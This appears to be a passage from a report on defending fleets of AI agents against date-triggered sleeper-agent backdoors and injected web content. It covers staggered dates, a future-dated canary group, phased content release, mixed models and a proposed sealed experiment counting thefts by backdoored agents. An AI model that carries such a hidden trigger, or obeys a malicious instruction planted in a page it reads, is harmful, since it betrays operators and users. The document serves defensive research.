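Regularly asking a model questions with known answers might also reveal a change quickly. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) combined such questions with a check for unusual replies and reported 92.5% accuracy. The evidence is weak because it comes from 40 responses by one model with one fixed trigger. The published counts also include 23 backdoored responses, although the test had only 20.

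#### Random delays and wrong dates

If the date change is staggered across agents over 24 hours, they have yesterday's date for an average of 12 hours. This should make little difference to tasks unrelated to time, since changing the date by one day mostly changes which errors a model makes rather than how many. It matters more for an agent that pays bills or files documents by a deadline. In the *ChronoState* experiment, giving a wrong time led to worse choices than giving no time.

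The delay should apply only to the date in the prompt, not to the machine's clock, because a wrong clock can make valid security certificates fail. Some agents would still receive the trigger on time, since they may see the true date in an email or a log. For overnight jobs, operators can leave the date correct and start each job at a random time. The only drawback is that some jobs will run later.

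#### A small group in the future

An operator could run copies of 100 real tasks every day with the date set 30 days ahead and the agents' tools disconnected from real systems. This would catch a flaw with a 3.65% activation rate about 98% of the time, a month before it reached the other agents. For a flaw with a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. The copied tasks use extra computing time, and someone has to move the dates in their documents forward too.

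In a *staged release*, a company gives a new model version to a few users first. This can reveal flaws that are already active, but a backdoor set to activate next year would pass every stage.

#### Phased exposure to new content

A service that stores web pages for agents could give each new version to only 1% of them for the first hour. If 10,000 agents would otherwise read a page in that hour, and it contained a malicious instruction that works half the time, about 50 would obey it instead of 5,000. The other agents would use the old version until the hour ended. This delay could do more harm than it prevents if the new version contained an urgent safety warning. For emails, the mail server would need to impose a similar delay.

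#### Mixed model versions

Running several models limits the share of instances that one flaw can affect, but makes it more likely that at least one model has a flaw. Suppose each model independently has a 2% chance of a serious date flaw.

| | One model | Four models, a quarter of instances each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some instances have a flaw | 2% | 7.8% |
| Chance that all instances have a flaw | 2% | 0.000016% |
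| Expected share of instances with a flaw | 2% | 2% |

The second row is too optimistic for real models, which share training data and methods. Even old and new versions of Azure's guest agent had the same leap-day bug. An operator using four models also has to test each one and adapt its prompts to it, and customers may get inconsistent answers. Keeping an old version in service for variety can preserve security weaknesses that the new version has fixed.

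### Which measures researchers have tested on AI systems

| Measure | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Sweeping the stated date | Zahran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured quiz scores; the former also tested refusals |
| Inserting invented news to look for latent flaws | None known |
| Searching for unknown triggers | Hughes and colleagues, Microsoft and Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with known backdoors |
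| Removing a backdoor without its trigger | Huang and colleagues tested one 8-billion-weight model, without date triggers |
| Staggering dates or content, or running a group in the future | None known; software engineers use random delays and staged releases |
| Mixing models | Dziemian and colleagues tested whether injected texts work on several models, but not date triggers |

A few hundred agents would be enough to test staggering. Researchers could put a date backdoor like SilentCall's into them in a sealed environment, change their dates at different times, and count the attempted thefts before a monitor raised the alarm. They could also count the agents that acted early because they found the new date somewhere other than the prompt.
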